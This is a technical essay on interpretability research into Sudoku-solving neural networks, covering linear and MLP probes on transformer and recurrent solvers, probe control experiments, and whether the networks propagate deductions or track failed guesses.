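At the clues-end token, Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer has read the whole puzzle but has not yet placed a digit. Linear probes on the residual stream at that token recover the elimination candidates of the empty cells almost perfectly. Similar probes identify the digit in a filled cell only about 80% of the time, even though that digit was in the input. The directions the probes learned suggest that the network records which digits each row, column and box contains, but not which cell holds which digit, which would explain the lower accuracy on filled cells.

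### Three sets of probes

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of linear probes after each of the network's eight layers.

| Probes | Question | Result at the clues-end token |
|---|---|---|
| 81 for cell contents | Which digit is in this cell? | About 80% correct at best |
| 729 for cell candidates | Is digit d an elimination candidate in this cell? | Exact match of 1.0 in layers 4 to 6, worse in layer 8 |
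| 243 for unit contents | Is digit d present in this unit? | Near-perfect from layer 4 onward |

The scores measure different things. The 80% for cell contents is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct digit gets the highest probability. Exact match turns each probability into a yes or no and counts a set of answers as correct only if every answer is. A probe that was right about each digit 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all nine digits of a cell right only 91% of the time.

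AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. It does not depend on where the cut-off between yes and no is set. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. The unit probes reach about 1.0 by layer 4 and stay there through layer 8. The content probes level off at about 0.98.

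Kniazev and Fijalkow describe a sharp transition at layer 4, between the layers that build the representation and those that use it.

### Why the candidates are readable and the clues are not

A linear classifier on the raw clues could identify every elimination candidate, so the perfect candidate scores mainly show that attention has brought the clues together in the residual stream at the clues-end token. The linear probe's failure to read cell contents there is more surprising, because that task is trivial on the raw clues, which contain one indicator for each pairing of cell and digit.

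Both results make sense if the stream holds unit contents. Let R, C and B be 1 if a digit is present in a cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 if it is absent. In an empty cell, the digit is an elimination candidate exactly when

R + C + B = 0

A linear probe can check this with a cut-off between 0 and 1.

However, two boards can have the same unit contents but different cell contents. For example, a 4×4 grid might have 1 and 2 in the first two cells of row 1, and 2 and 1 in the first two cells of row 3. Swapping the 1s and 2s changes all four cells, but every row, column and box still contains the same digits. A probe that reads only unit contents could not distinguish the two boards, however complex it was. The empty cells also have the same elimination candidates on both boards, so a network that fills singles doesn't need to distinguish them either.

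A rough calculation shows how well a probe could guess the clues from unit contents. OpenML (2022), a platform for sharing datasets, hosts a copy of the puzzle collection, and its description puts most of the puzzles at 23 to 26 clues. About 30% of cells are therefore filled at the start. The digit in a filled cell is always present in all three of the cell's units, but another digit may be as well. In the solved grid, that other digit has a 1 in 2 chance of sharing the cell's row or column inside the box, in which case two clues are enough to put it in all three units. Otherwise it takes three. If clues are scattered at random, the probability is

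q = ½ (0.3² + 0.3³) ≈ 0.06

A probe that chose at random among the digits present in all three units would then be right with probability

(1 − (1 − q)⁹) / 9q ≈ 0.80

This matches the measured accuracy. The same assumptions predict an AUC of about 0.97, close to the measured 0.98. Unit contents alone could therefore account for most of what the content probes recover. The agreement doesn't prove that the probes work this way, since real clues are not scattered at random.

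Other probes detect whether a cell is filled, with an AUC of 1.0 in layers 3 to 6. This information and the unit contents are enough to list the elimination candidates of every empty cell. They require 81 facts for the filled cells and 243 for the units, far fewer than a full record of the clues, which would cover 729 possible placements. The network can still access the clues because their tokens remain in the sequence, where later positions can attend to them.

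The candidate probes become less accurate at layer 8, although the unit probes are still near-perfect there. This can happen because a probe for one unit needs only the correct side of a cut-off, while a sum over three units also depends on how strongly the stream encodes each fact. Suppose the scores for absent digits range from −1 to −10, and a present digit scores +2. A candidate with three weak absences has a total of −3. A digit that is present in one unit and strongly absent from the other two has a total of −18, so it looks more like a candidate although it isn't one. Perfect candidate probes in layers 4 to 6 therefore show that the stream encodes the unit facts evenly enough for a probe to combine them, which perfect unit probes alone would not show.

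### The same probes later in the trace

Kniazev and Fijalkow also applied the unit probes they had trained at the clues-end token, unchanged, to every later position in the trace. Exact match fell as the grid filled up, but AUC stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7 over the whole trace and dipped only to about 0.98 for layer 8. They attribute the fall in exact match to the probes' fixed biases, not to any loss of the underlying directions.

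For example, suppose a probe for "5 is in row 1" scores boards +4 when the 5 is present and −4 when it is absent, with the cut-off at 0. Forty placements later, every score is 6 points lower, at −2 with the 5 and −10 without it. Boards with the 5 still score higher, so AUC is still 1.0, but the probe classifies every board as lacking the 5. Moving the cut-off to −6 would correct all the errors without changing the probe's direction.

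Part of the difficulty is that a digit is a candidate in about 40% of cases at the start but only about 10% after 30 steps, and a probe's bias reflects the proportion of "yes" cases in its training data. The probe's scores must also have changed, because a cut-off that separates all "yes" cases from all "no" cases stays correct when only their proportions change.

Attention may cause the probes' scores to shift as a row fills. The weights that a head gives to different positions add up to 1, so each digit in the row may receive a smaller share as more are added, which would push the probe's score for a present digit toward "absent". The layer-8 probes fail in this direction. Their mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer, approaches 1.0 at the end of the trace. Every unit contains every digit by then, so the probes must be almost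 certain that digits are missing.

The AUC result shows only that some cut-off would work for boards at the same stage, not that a single cut-off would work from beginning to end. The network's later layers have fixed weights and biases too, yet the network still fills the last cells correctly. It may compare digits with one another, which would cancel any shift common to all of them, or it may adjust for how full the grid is.

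### The geometry of the candidate directions

If the network stores unit contents, probes for cells that share a unit should have a component in common, whereas probes for separately stored candidates could have unrelated directions. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this by measuring the cosine between probes for the same digit in different cells. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a 576-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

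Suppose that the presence of a digit in each unit has its own direction, and that all these directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The candidate direction for a cell is then

w = −(u_row + u_column + u_box)

and has a squared length of 3. If two cells share one unit, the dot product of their candidate directions is 1, so the cosine is 1/3. If they share a box and also a row or column, the dot product is 2 and the cosine is 2/3. Cells with no unit in common have a cosine of 0.

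Alternatively, the residual stream may hold only the individual clues, in mutually perpendicular directions, and the probe may add them up. If each probe gives equal weight to the digit's indicators at its cell's 20 peers, the cosine between two probes for the same digit is the number of peers their cells share, divided by 20. If each probe also includes its own cell with the same weight, it covers 21 cells and the cosines change somewhat.

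The table compares the three predictions with the averages measured at layer 6, using r7c4 as an example. A band is a row of three boxes, and a stack is a column of three boxes.

| Relation to r7c4 | Example | Measured | Unit directions | Raw clues, 20 peers | Raw clues, 21 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same row and box | r7c5 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Same column and box | r8c4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
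| Same row only | r7c8 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Same column only | r1c4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Same box only | r8c5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Same band, no shared unit | r8c8 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Same stack, no shared unit | r1c5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Neither | r1c1 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The values for cells that share a unit fit the unit account very well, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because an account based on raw clues, with equal weights on a cell's 20 peers, predicts almost the same values. Using only the 20 peers is the natural choice if the probes only have to handle empty cells. Only the 21-cell version, which also includes the cell itself, predicts clearly different values.

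Cells that share a band or stack but no unit distinguish the two accounts much better. For example, r7c4 and r8c8 have six peers in common, because row 7 runs through the box that contains r8c8 and row 8 runs through the box that contains r7c4. If the probes for these two cells add up raw clues, their cosine should be about 0.3, but the measured value is 0.06. A clue in row 7 of r8c8's box changes the contents of both the row and the box, but the network seems to record the two changes in nearly perpendicular directions.

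The values in the raw-clue columns are calculated by assuming that a probe weights all peers equally and that the network gives the clues mutually perpendicular directions. Either assumption could be wrong. Training probes on the raw clues and comparing their cosines would give measured values instead.

The layer-6 cosines provide a check on the equal weights in the unit account. If the row, column and box directions contributed to w with different strengths, the cosine for cells sharing only a row would be the row direction's share of w's squared length, and likewise for columns and boxes. The three cosines would then differ but still add up to 1. The measured values are 0.339, 0.326 and 0.340, which add up to 1.005.

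The pattern is less regular in other layers. At layer 3, before the unit probes become near-perfect, cells that share only a box have a cosine of 0.56, compared with 0.39 for a shared row and 0.31 for a shared column. At layer 8, the band and stack values rise to 0.22 and even cells with nothing in common reach 0.12, so the probes there share some component unrelated to units. The candidate probes also get worse at this layer.

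A more general reason for caution is that a probe's direction shows how to read a fact from the activations, not necessarily how the network writes it there. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's read and write directions can be almost perpendicular, and that different features can have almost identical probe directions. These cases disappear if the read and write vectors all have lengths close to 1, but training a probe doesn't guarantee this.

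Plain cosines can also be noisy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of language models, the plain cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked in another domain. A version weighted by the covariance Σ of the activations accounted for 98%:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It would not settle the Sudoku question, because candidates in the same row are correlated however the network stores them. A 5 anywhere in row 7 rules out 5 for all the row's empty cells. The plain cosine is more relevant here, and noise in directions along which the activations hardly vary would more likely blur the thirds than create them.

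The output layer provides evidence that does not depend on a probe, because the network itself learned one vector for each of the 729 placements to compute its logits. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the vectors for two placements have a cosine of about 0.20 if the placements share a digit and a row, and 0.37 if they also share the box. Vectors for unrelated placements are nearly perpendicular. These values are lower than those for the probes, and a shared box alone gives only about 0.07, so the output vectors are not simply sums of three equal unit directions. Still, the vectors the network uses to read the residual stream also reflect rows, columns and boxes. Patching experiments can test whether the network's placements depend on the directions that the probes found.

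### Linear and nonlinear probes on HRM

For elimination candidates in the transformer, linear probes reach an exact match of 1.0, so a nonlinear probe cannot improve on them. Linear probes make more errors in the recurrent solver HRM, and the MLP probes that Rodrigues and Kang trained on the same data corrected few of those errors.

The probes had six targets: the cell's digit, with blank as a tenth option; whether the cell was a clue; whether its current digit was correct; and three for whether that digit also appeared elsewhere in the cell's row, column or box. Each probe read the vector of a single cell after the last segment. The researchers used 32,400 cells for training and 8,100 for validation, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

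On average, the MLP probes were 0.68 percentage points more accurate than the linear ones on the high-level state H and 0.08 points less accurate on the low-level state L. They gained no more than 1.9 points over the linear probes on any target. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that these variables are mostly available to a linear probe. The same kind of MLP probe gained up to 17.4 points on HRM's low-level state for mazes, so the method can detect nonlinear information when there is enough of it.

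None of the six targets is a candidate set. The three that detect repeated digits come closest, because they also depend on the contents of the cell's peers. But each concerns only the digit currently in the cell, while a candidate set records whether each of the nine digits could go there. The comparison would look the same whether HRM represented the other eight digits nonlinearly or not at all.

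Small gains are also weak evidence that no further information exists. An MLP of this kind can reproduce any linear probe exactly, so an average gain below zero means that training sometimes found a worse solution than the linear one. More data or a different probe might have extracted more. Some targets also had little room for improvement. For example, the linear probe already identified the cell's digit from H with 98.9% accuracy.

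That figure is not comparable to the 80% for cell contents in the transformer, because the probing tasks differ. In HRM, the probe reads each cell's digit from that cell's own vector, whereas in the transformer it has to read all 81 cells from a single vector at the clues-end token.

The HRM probes also have a different geometry. In H, the directions for a repeated digit in the row, column and box are nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.95. HRM may represent conflicts without distinguishing which unit they occur in, or the three probes may all rely on a sign that the digit is wrong, since a wrong digit often conflicts with several units at once. Probe directions are only partly reproducible. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained a probe for the same target with a different seed, the two directions had an average cosine of about 0.71.

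If the MLP probes had done much better, the result would have needed checking against control labels, which test how much a probe can learn by itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a two-layer MLP probe for an object's colour in six language models. The correct answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked options in 82% to 88% of cases. On control labels, the figure was as high or higher in every model, at 88% to 99%, so the high score was not evidence that the models encoded the colour.

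An MLP probe for cell contents in the transformer would be similarly hard to interpret. If it scored above 80%, the residual stream might contain the clues in a nonlinear form, or the probe might be deducing some of the digits itself by combining the unit contents with the list of filled cells.

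## Controls that separate the network's work from the probe's

A linear probe can score well on candidate sets even if the network learned nothing about them in training. The probe may be able to read the answer directly from the clues, an untrained network of the same design may pass the clues on to the probe, the probe may compute the answer itself, or one answer may be so common that always giving it scores well. Each possibility has its own control experiment. Kniazev and Fijalkow report scores too close to perfect to be explained by common answers, but they include no controls for the other three possibilities. Rodrigues and Kang's scores for HRM may be little better than the score from always giving the more common answer.

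### The clues and the untrained network

To measure how much the input gives away, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw clues. For elimination candidates, a perfect linear rule on the clues exists, so no probe on the residual stream can beat this baseline. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a general version for language models, which is that a representation computed from a sentence contains no more information about any property than the sentence itself. They propose reporting the gain over a simpler baseline:

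G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here T is the property, R is the representation, and c is a function that reduces R to something simpler, such as the identity of a single word. I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable gives about another. When the property was part of speech, the language model BERT had a positive estimated gain over word vectors that don't depend on context in only five of eleven languages.

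A Sudoku baseline has to include all the clues. Studies of language models often compare a deep layer with the embedding of the same token, but that comparison is uninformative at the clues-end token, which is identical in every puzzle. Its embedding contains no information about the clues, so any later layer would look good by comparison.

Probing an untrained network shows how much the architecture contributes to a probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that read the same word vectors. Probes on untrained networks do much worse when the answer takes several steps to compute. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that follow a permutation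 for several hops, probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance. Probes for elimination candidates need this control more than most because the candidates are a simple function of the input.

No one appears to have published results from probing an untrained Sudoku transformer, but a rough calculation suggests how well the probe would do. Before training, attention heads weigh all positions about equally, so the clues-end token receives roughly a sum of random vectors, one per clue. The 729 possible clues share 576 dimensions, so they interfere slightly with one another, and the interference grows with the number of cells a question covers. With 24 clues, a linear probe should get about 90% of the individual candidate questions right, but all nine answers for a cell less than half the time. Kniazev and Fijalkow's exact match of 1.0 would probably still beat this baseline,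 though by less than it beats chance.

### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, and the probe had to predict that label wherever the word appeared. A language model has no reason to encode such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure is

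selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may come from the probe's flexibility. ELMo's second layer and the untrained network had almost equal accuracies, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6 points.

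For Sudoku, the method needs control labels that are arbitrary but still follow from the board. If each puzzle were given a random label, a probe could memorise the labels but couldn't predict them for new puzzles, because each puzzle produces a unique vector at the clues-end token. Control accuracy would therefore be at chance, and selectivity high, for any probe.

HRM has a vector for every cell, so researchers could copy the original control task more closely by assigning a random yes or no label to each of the 729 pairings of a cell with its current digit. Each pairing would appear about 44 times on average in Rodrigues and Kang's 32,400 training cells. Their MLP probes could probably memorise most of the labels, while a linear probe has far fewer parameters with which to do so.

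*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a narrower control. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so the control probe can use only the position. The Sudoku equivalent would shuffle candidate labels among boards with the same number of empty cells. If the real probe still outperformed the control probe, the number of empty cells could not explain the difference.

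A high control score can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on a control task of this kind, using a method that was least able to learn a task by itself in the paper's other tests. The paper's explanation is that a representation can encode the information needed to predict labels even when those labels are random. For instance, a word's identity is enough to look up its random label.

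Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort as well as accuracy. They calculate how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

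L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

On ELMo's word vectors, a probe predicted random labels more accurately than real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but encoding the random labels took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. In another experiment, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for a trained network and 95.7% for one with random weights above the word vectors. Encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained network and 294 with the random one.

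Comparing probes by the number of training puzzles they need and the length of the code they produce would be especially useful for elimination candidates, because probes on the raw clues and on the residual stream can both approach 100% accuracy. A probe on the clues has to learn separate weights for a cell's 20 peers. If the residual stream encodes which digits are in each row, column and box, a probe there only has to combine three directions, so it should need fewer puzzles and produce a shorter code.

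### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang favour simple probes. They argue that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input. They also found that their MLP probe often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspect that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them itself.

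Pimentel and colleagues argue the opposite, that researchers should use the best probe they can train because a weak one underestimates the information in a representation. They consider the nouns in -s a reason to build a better probe. In terms of information, they see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves a lot of it.

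They acknowledge that their own theorem limits this position. A perfect probe would score the same on the input as on any representation that preserves the input's information, so we could learn nothing about the network from its scores. They conclude that future work should measure how easily a probe can extract the information, and they grant that simple probes may show whether later parts of a network could readily use it.

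The clues in a Sudoku determine its solution, so if a layer merely copied all the clues to the clues-end token, a perfect probe could work out the finished grid from that token. Researchers therefore need a probe too weak to compute the result itself when they want to show that the network has computed it, but they need the strongest probe available to show that information is missing, since a weak one may fail to extract it. Kniazev and Fijalkow use linear probes for both purposes. These are suited to showing that unit contents are present in a usable form, but less suited to showing that the contents of individual cells are absent.

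### False units

A false unit is a set of nine scattered cells that do not form a row, column or box. A probe has to predict whether digit d is among the clues in those cells. From the raw clues, this is as easy as making the same prediction for a row, since both need only a sum over nine indicators. A probe should therefore read false units as accurately as real ones from a network that merely stores the clues, but less accurately from a network that keeps only unit contents.

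If several cells of a false unit lie in one row, the row's contents partly determine the answer. A better false unit has exactly one cell in every row, column and box, for example r1c1, r2c4, r3c7, r4c2, r5c5, r6c8, r7c3, r8c6 and r9c9. There are 46,656 such sets, the same arrangements the Nishio rule checks.

For these sets, unit contents are almost useless to a linear probe. Suppose the probe gives the presence of d in row r the weight αᵣ, in column c the weight β_c and in box b the weight γ_b. A clue d in a cell then adds

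αᵣ + β_c + γ_b

to the score. Because the false unit has one cell in every row, column and box, the average of this sum over its nine cells is

(Σα + Σβ + Σγ) / 9

and the average over all 81 cells is the same. No choice of weights can make the probe favour the false unit over the rest of the board. It can still use indirect hints, such as how many of the nine cells are filled and how often d appears on the board.

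A powerful probe could guess better, but not perfectly, because boards with the same unit contents can differ in what a false unit contains. The two 4×4 boards in the previous section have the same unit contents, but the 1s and 2s in rows 1 and 3 are swapped. The false unit r1c1, r2c3, r3c2 and r4c4 contains a 1 on the first board but not on the second.

The table compares two hypothetical networks with the published results. The first column of estimates uses the same rough calculation as before and applies both to an untrained network and to one that stores the clues in random directions of equal strength.

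| Linear probe's question | Random sum of the clues | Only unit contents and filled cells | Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this filled cell? | about 99% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Is the digit in this real unit? | about 95% | 100% | near-perfect |
| Is the digit in this false unit? | about 95% | little above 74% | not measured |

A probe that always answered "no" would score 74% on false units, because a digit appears among a false unit's clues only about 26% of the time. The rate is about 30% for real units. It is lower for false units because they can contain the same digit more than once. AUC would allow a fair comparison despite this difference.

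### What the transformer studies report

Shah and colleagues trained no probe, so their output readout needs no control for a probe's flexibility, but other output readouts need a similar control. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) describes a decoder that searches for a valid grid among a recursive Sudoku solver's top k digits for each cell. With k = 4, the decoder solved 754 of 1,000 puzzles, compared with 531 for the network alone. The paper also reports a run with k = 9, which discards the network's ranking and measures what the search achieves unaided.

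Kniazev and Fijalkow tested their probes on separate puzzles, but they report no results for a classifier on the raw clues, an untrained network, a control task or description length. Their list of limitations does not mention these gaps. Two of their results partly make up for the missing controls.

Unit probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on later layers, while those trained on any of layers 4 to 7 work almost perfectly on the others. An untrained network would probably show no such jump at layer 4. In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length was practically the same at both layers of the randomly initialised network.

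However, the jump may only mark the layer where attention brings the clues to the clues-end token. A probe could then read any simple sum over the clues, whether or not it corresponds to a unit. Probes for filled cells already have an AUC of 1.0 at layer 3, so some information about the clues arrives earlier, but it could be the clues' positions without their digits. Training false-unit probes at every layer would distinguish the explanations. If they also improved sharply at layer 4, the jump would reflect attention gathering the clues.

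The 80% ceiling on probe accuracy for cell contents is stronger evidence. If the network stored the clues evenly, a probe should be able to read cell contents almost perfectly, and it might do so even from an untrained network. Instead, probes read unit contents from the trained network better than cell contents, as expected if it keeps unit contents selectively.

The ceiling could instead reflect a shortage of training examples. Only about 30% of cells are filled at the start, so 5,120 puzzles provide roughly 1,500 filled examples per cell, or 170 for each digit. The probe uses them to fit nine sets of 577 numbers, whereas each unit probe fits one set on all 5,120 puzzles. If the clues lay in random directions of equal strength, this would be enough, because comparing a new vector with the average vector for each digit should give about 99% accuracy. But the probe could need far more data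 if the network stores individual clues much more weakly than unit contents.

Training the probe on most of Kniazev and Fijalkow's test set of 150,000 puzzles would provide tens of thousands of filled examples per cell. If accuracy stayed at 80%, that would rule out a shortage of data as the cause. False units avoid this shortage because every puzzle provides a label for every question.

### Class balance in the HRM probes

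The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For elimination candidates, always answering "no" is right about 60% of the time at the start of a trace and 90% after 30 steps. This imbalance doesn't inflate Kniazev and Fijalkow's main results, because a constant answer does badly on exact match and has an AUC of only 0.5.

Rodrigues and Kang report plain accuracy, and their tables omit the share of cells in each class. For the probe that predicts whether a cell's current digit is correct, the share of correct cells can be estimated from HRM's own cell accuracy. In their intervention experiments, they report this accuracy as 81.8% on 1,000 puzzles and 78.3% on another sample. Holding H at its value after the first segment lowered accuracy on the 1,000 puzzles by 9.1 points, so about 73% of cells must be correct after the first segment.

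| | After the first segment | After the last segment |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe on H | 71.3% | 82.5% |
| Correctness probe on L | 67.7% | 83.3% |
| Always answering "correct" (estimate) | about 73% | about 78% to 82% |

The probes are at most about five points more accurate than a constant answer after the last segment, and may be no more accurate after the first. Rodrigues and Kang interpret the rising accuracy as a sign that correctness becomes easier to decode, but much of the rise could come from HRM filling more cells correctly, which makes "correct" a better guess.

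The probes for repeated digits reach 88.3% for rows, 87.8% for columns and 87.5% for boxes on H. If 12% of cells had a repeated digit in their row, always answering "no" would score 88%. That share is plausible because HRM solves roughly half the puzzles and solved grids contain no repeats, so about a quarter of the cells in the failed grids would have to be involved in a repeat.

These probes may still have found some real signal, since their directions were partly aligned between seeds (average cosine about 0.71). Several of Rodrigues and Kang's maze probes on H had accuracies between 77.8% and 84.9%, but their directions were barely aligned between seeds (cosines of 0.02 to 0.19). The alignment in Sudoku is weaker evidence if the seeds shared most of their training cells.

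How Rodrigues and Kang divided the cells also matters. The 40,500 cells make up exactly 500 grids, but they report separate training and test puzzles only for the maze probes. If they divided the Sudoku cells individually, the validation cells came from grids that also supplied training cells. *Inside the Loop* avoids this by repeating its probes with entire prompts held out.

A linear probe scores high at reading a cell's digit from H because HRM's output layer computes its digits from that same vector, so the probe only has to learn something close to the output layer's weights. For the correctness and repeated-digit probes, Rodrigues and Kang could resolve the uncertainty by reporting AUC, or the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cells, which is 50% for any constant answer.

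## Whether networks carry deductions beyond the digits already placed

A solver propagates constraints when it draws a conclusion from a digit that it has deduced but not yet written down. The candidate and unit probes on Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer test only whether the network keeps track of the digits already on the board, because the probe labels depend only on those digits. No one has shown directly that a Sudoku network propagates through several deductions internally, and the evidence from recurrent solvers is mixed.

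The five-clue 4×4 grid used earlier shows the difference. The elimination candidates of r3c1 are 2 and 4. A solver must work out that r3c3 is 4 before it can conclude that r3c1 is 2. A network limited to bookkeeping still treats 4 as possible in r3c1 until r3c3 is filled.

A model can track the digits already placed and still fail on hard puzzles. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) describes SRM, a diffusion model that fills one cell at a time and cannot revise its choices. On hard puzzles with a single solution, its early placements break almost no rules, yet the first cell it fills already contradicts the solution in more than half of the grids. SRM avoids digits already placed in a cell's peers but often picks digits that only further reasoning would exclude. On puzzles this hard, that reasoning may include trial and error as well as singles.

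### Decoding candidates round by round

Researchers could test propagation directly by computing the candidate sets that remain after each round of singles and training separate probes for each round at every layer of a transformer or every step of a recurrent solver. If the network propagates, the candidate sets from later rounds should become decodable at later layers or steps.

A probe for round 3 could score well by reading the original elimination candidates, because most candidates stay the same from one round to the next. A network that found the solution by another route would also appear to have completed all the rounds, because every digit that a round removes is wrong. To avoid both problems, the probe could learn to separate the wrong digits that a given round removes from the wrong digits that survive it. In the 4×4 grid, for example, 4 is wrong in r3c1 and 1 is wrong in r4c1,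 but the first round removes only the 4.

If a network only tracks the digits already placed, a probe trained on its activations would do no better than one trained on the raw clues. The digits from all rounds of deduction might become decodable at once, rather than round by round, if the network jumped straight to the solution.

No published study appears to have run the round-by-round test on a Sudoku network. The closest result for a transformer comes from Kniazev and Fijalkow, whose network already favours the correct digit for a naked single just before its last MLP, which contains neurons dedicated to such cells. This is a single deduction from the current board. The round-by-round test would show whether the network also makes a second deduction from the first before it places any digit.

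### Traces as working memory

A transformer trained on solving traces has little need to propagate internally. Once it writes a placement, later positions can attend to that token as they would to a clue. In the 4×4 grid, the network can write 4 in r3c3, which makes r3c1 a naked single. Each step then needs only enough depth to gather the digits and find one forced cell. A puzzle with 24 clues has 57 empty cells, so an eight-layer transformer that never guesses runs 57 × 8 = 456 layers in sequence, with at most eight used for any single prediction.

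Working out a later round in advance would also hardly help Kniazev and Fijalkow's network predict the next token, because the solver that generated its training data randomizes the order of its placements and guesses. If the round-by-round test found no propagation in this network, the reason could be its training rather than a limit of transformers.

Shah and colleagues' network is a more promising subject because its training traces omit the solver's eliminations. When a placement depends on an elimination, the network has to compute both in a single pass or find the digit another way.

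In the harder experiment with a fixed cell order, the network fills the grid from top left to bottom right, so it often has to place a digit that only a long chain of deductions would settle, before any of the intermediate digits are on the board. Accuracy drops sharply with this order, which suggests that any propagation the network does in one pass is a poor substitute for writing out the steps.

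However, the solver's order is not always the best for a network. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) reports results for an eight-layer masked diffusion transformer whose input also includes each digit it has filled in. The network got more blank cells right when it filled the cells it was most confident about first than when it followed any of the solver-derived orders tested. Which cells are easy for the network may therefore not match the solver's rounds.

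In 2022, Nam and colleagues found that their small transformers learned hidden singles reliably when they wrote out checks of the unit's other cells, but not when they had to answer in a single pass. They also tested the step-by-step networks on digits that had not appeared as the target in their hidden-single training. The networks still listed the right cells, and their final answers agreed with their written checks. The errors occurred only at empty cells, where the network had to search the cell's peers for the digit, so the weak point was elimination rather than combining the results. However, the experiment tested only a single deduction, not a chain of them.

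### A failed guess

Backtracking requires information that the current board doesn't show. When a solver retracts a failed guess, the board looks as it did before the guess, but the solver has ruled out that digit for that cell.

A preliminary observation suggests that Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer may keep a record of failed guesses. In one puzzle, the cell in row 6, column 7 could hold 1 or 5. At the push token that opened the guess, a unit probe correctly classified 5 as available in column 7. The network tried 5, reached a contradiction several steps later, and wrote a pop token, which retracted the guess, followed by another push token. At this second push token, the probe classified 5 as unavailable in column 7, although the retraction had removed it from the board. After the network placed its next guess, a 1 in the same cell, the probe classified 5 as available again.

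The timing would make sense if the network were marking the failed digit, because it has to choose a different digit at the second push token. But the mark would not be a valid deduction about the column, because if 5 cannot go in row 6, it has to go somewhere else in column 7. The probe's output would fit a temporary ban on repeating the guess better than an updated candidate list.

A simpler explanation is that the network had not finished cancelling the retracted placement. The token that placed the 5 was still in the sequence, and the pop token came only one position before the second push token. The probe's cut-off may also be wrong at push tokens, since it was trained only on the clues-end token.

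One example shows that this pattern can occur, but not how often or why. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by probing the other digits placed in failed branches. If cancellation is slow, probes should classify all of those digits as still present at the second push token. If the network instead marks failed guesses, probes should classify only the guessed digit that way, and removing the mark should make the network more likely to repeat the guess. Even a confirmed mark would not be evidence of a chain of deductions, because it would only preserve the memory of a failed attempt that the trace already records.

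### Full proposals and undecided cells

Recurrent solvers cannot rely on written placements, so any chain of deductions must take place in their hidden states. Researchers can follow some of this process by passing the intermediate states through the network's output layer.

Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, decoded the states of AIR, a network that has HRM's two states but updates both with the same four-layer transformer. Only the updates of the low-level state L receive the puzzle. At every step, the high-level state H decoded to a complete grid, even when the grid was wrong. L left some cells blank, and the blank cells changed from step to step. All five networks they trained on Sudoku showed this pattern. When they fed the puzzle into both updates, the blanks largely disappeared and average accuracy fell from about 59% to 51%.

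Blanks that move around are more consistent with revision than with pure propagation. Under pure propagation, blanks marking unsolved cells would only disappear, because a cell that follows from the clues stays settled. A blank also doesn't show which digits remain possible, so it is not a candidate set.

Shen and colleagues warn that the decoded grids do not establish what either state computes. The training loss applies only to H and rewards full solutions, so training does not encourage H to output blanks. The output layer was never trained to decode L.

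In their attention measurements, a larger share of each cell's attention in the deepest layer went to its 20 peers during L updates than during H updates, by 0.24 for cells with no rule violations nearby. In the two deeper layers, L updates also gave extra weight to peers whose current digits broke a rule. A solver that repairs a full but faulty grid needs to find such conflicts, whereas elimination needs the digits of all filled peers, whether or not they conflict.

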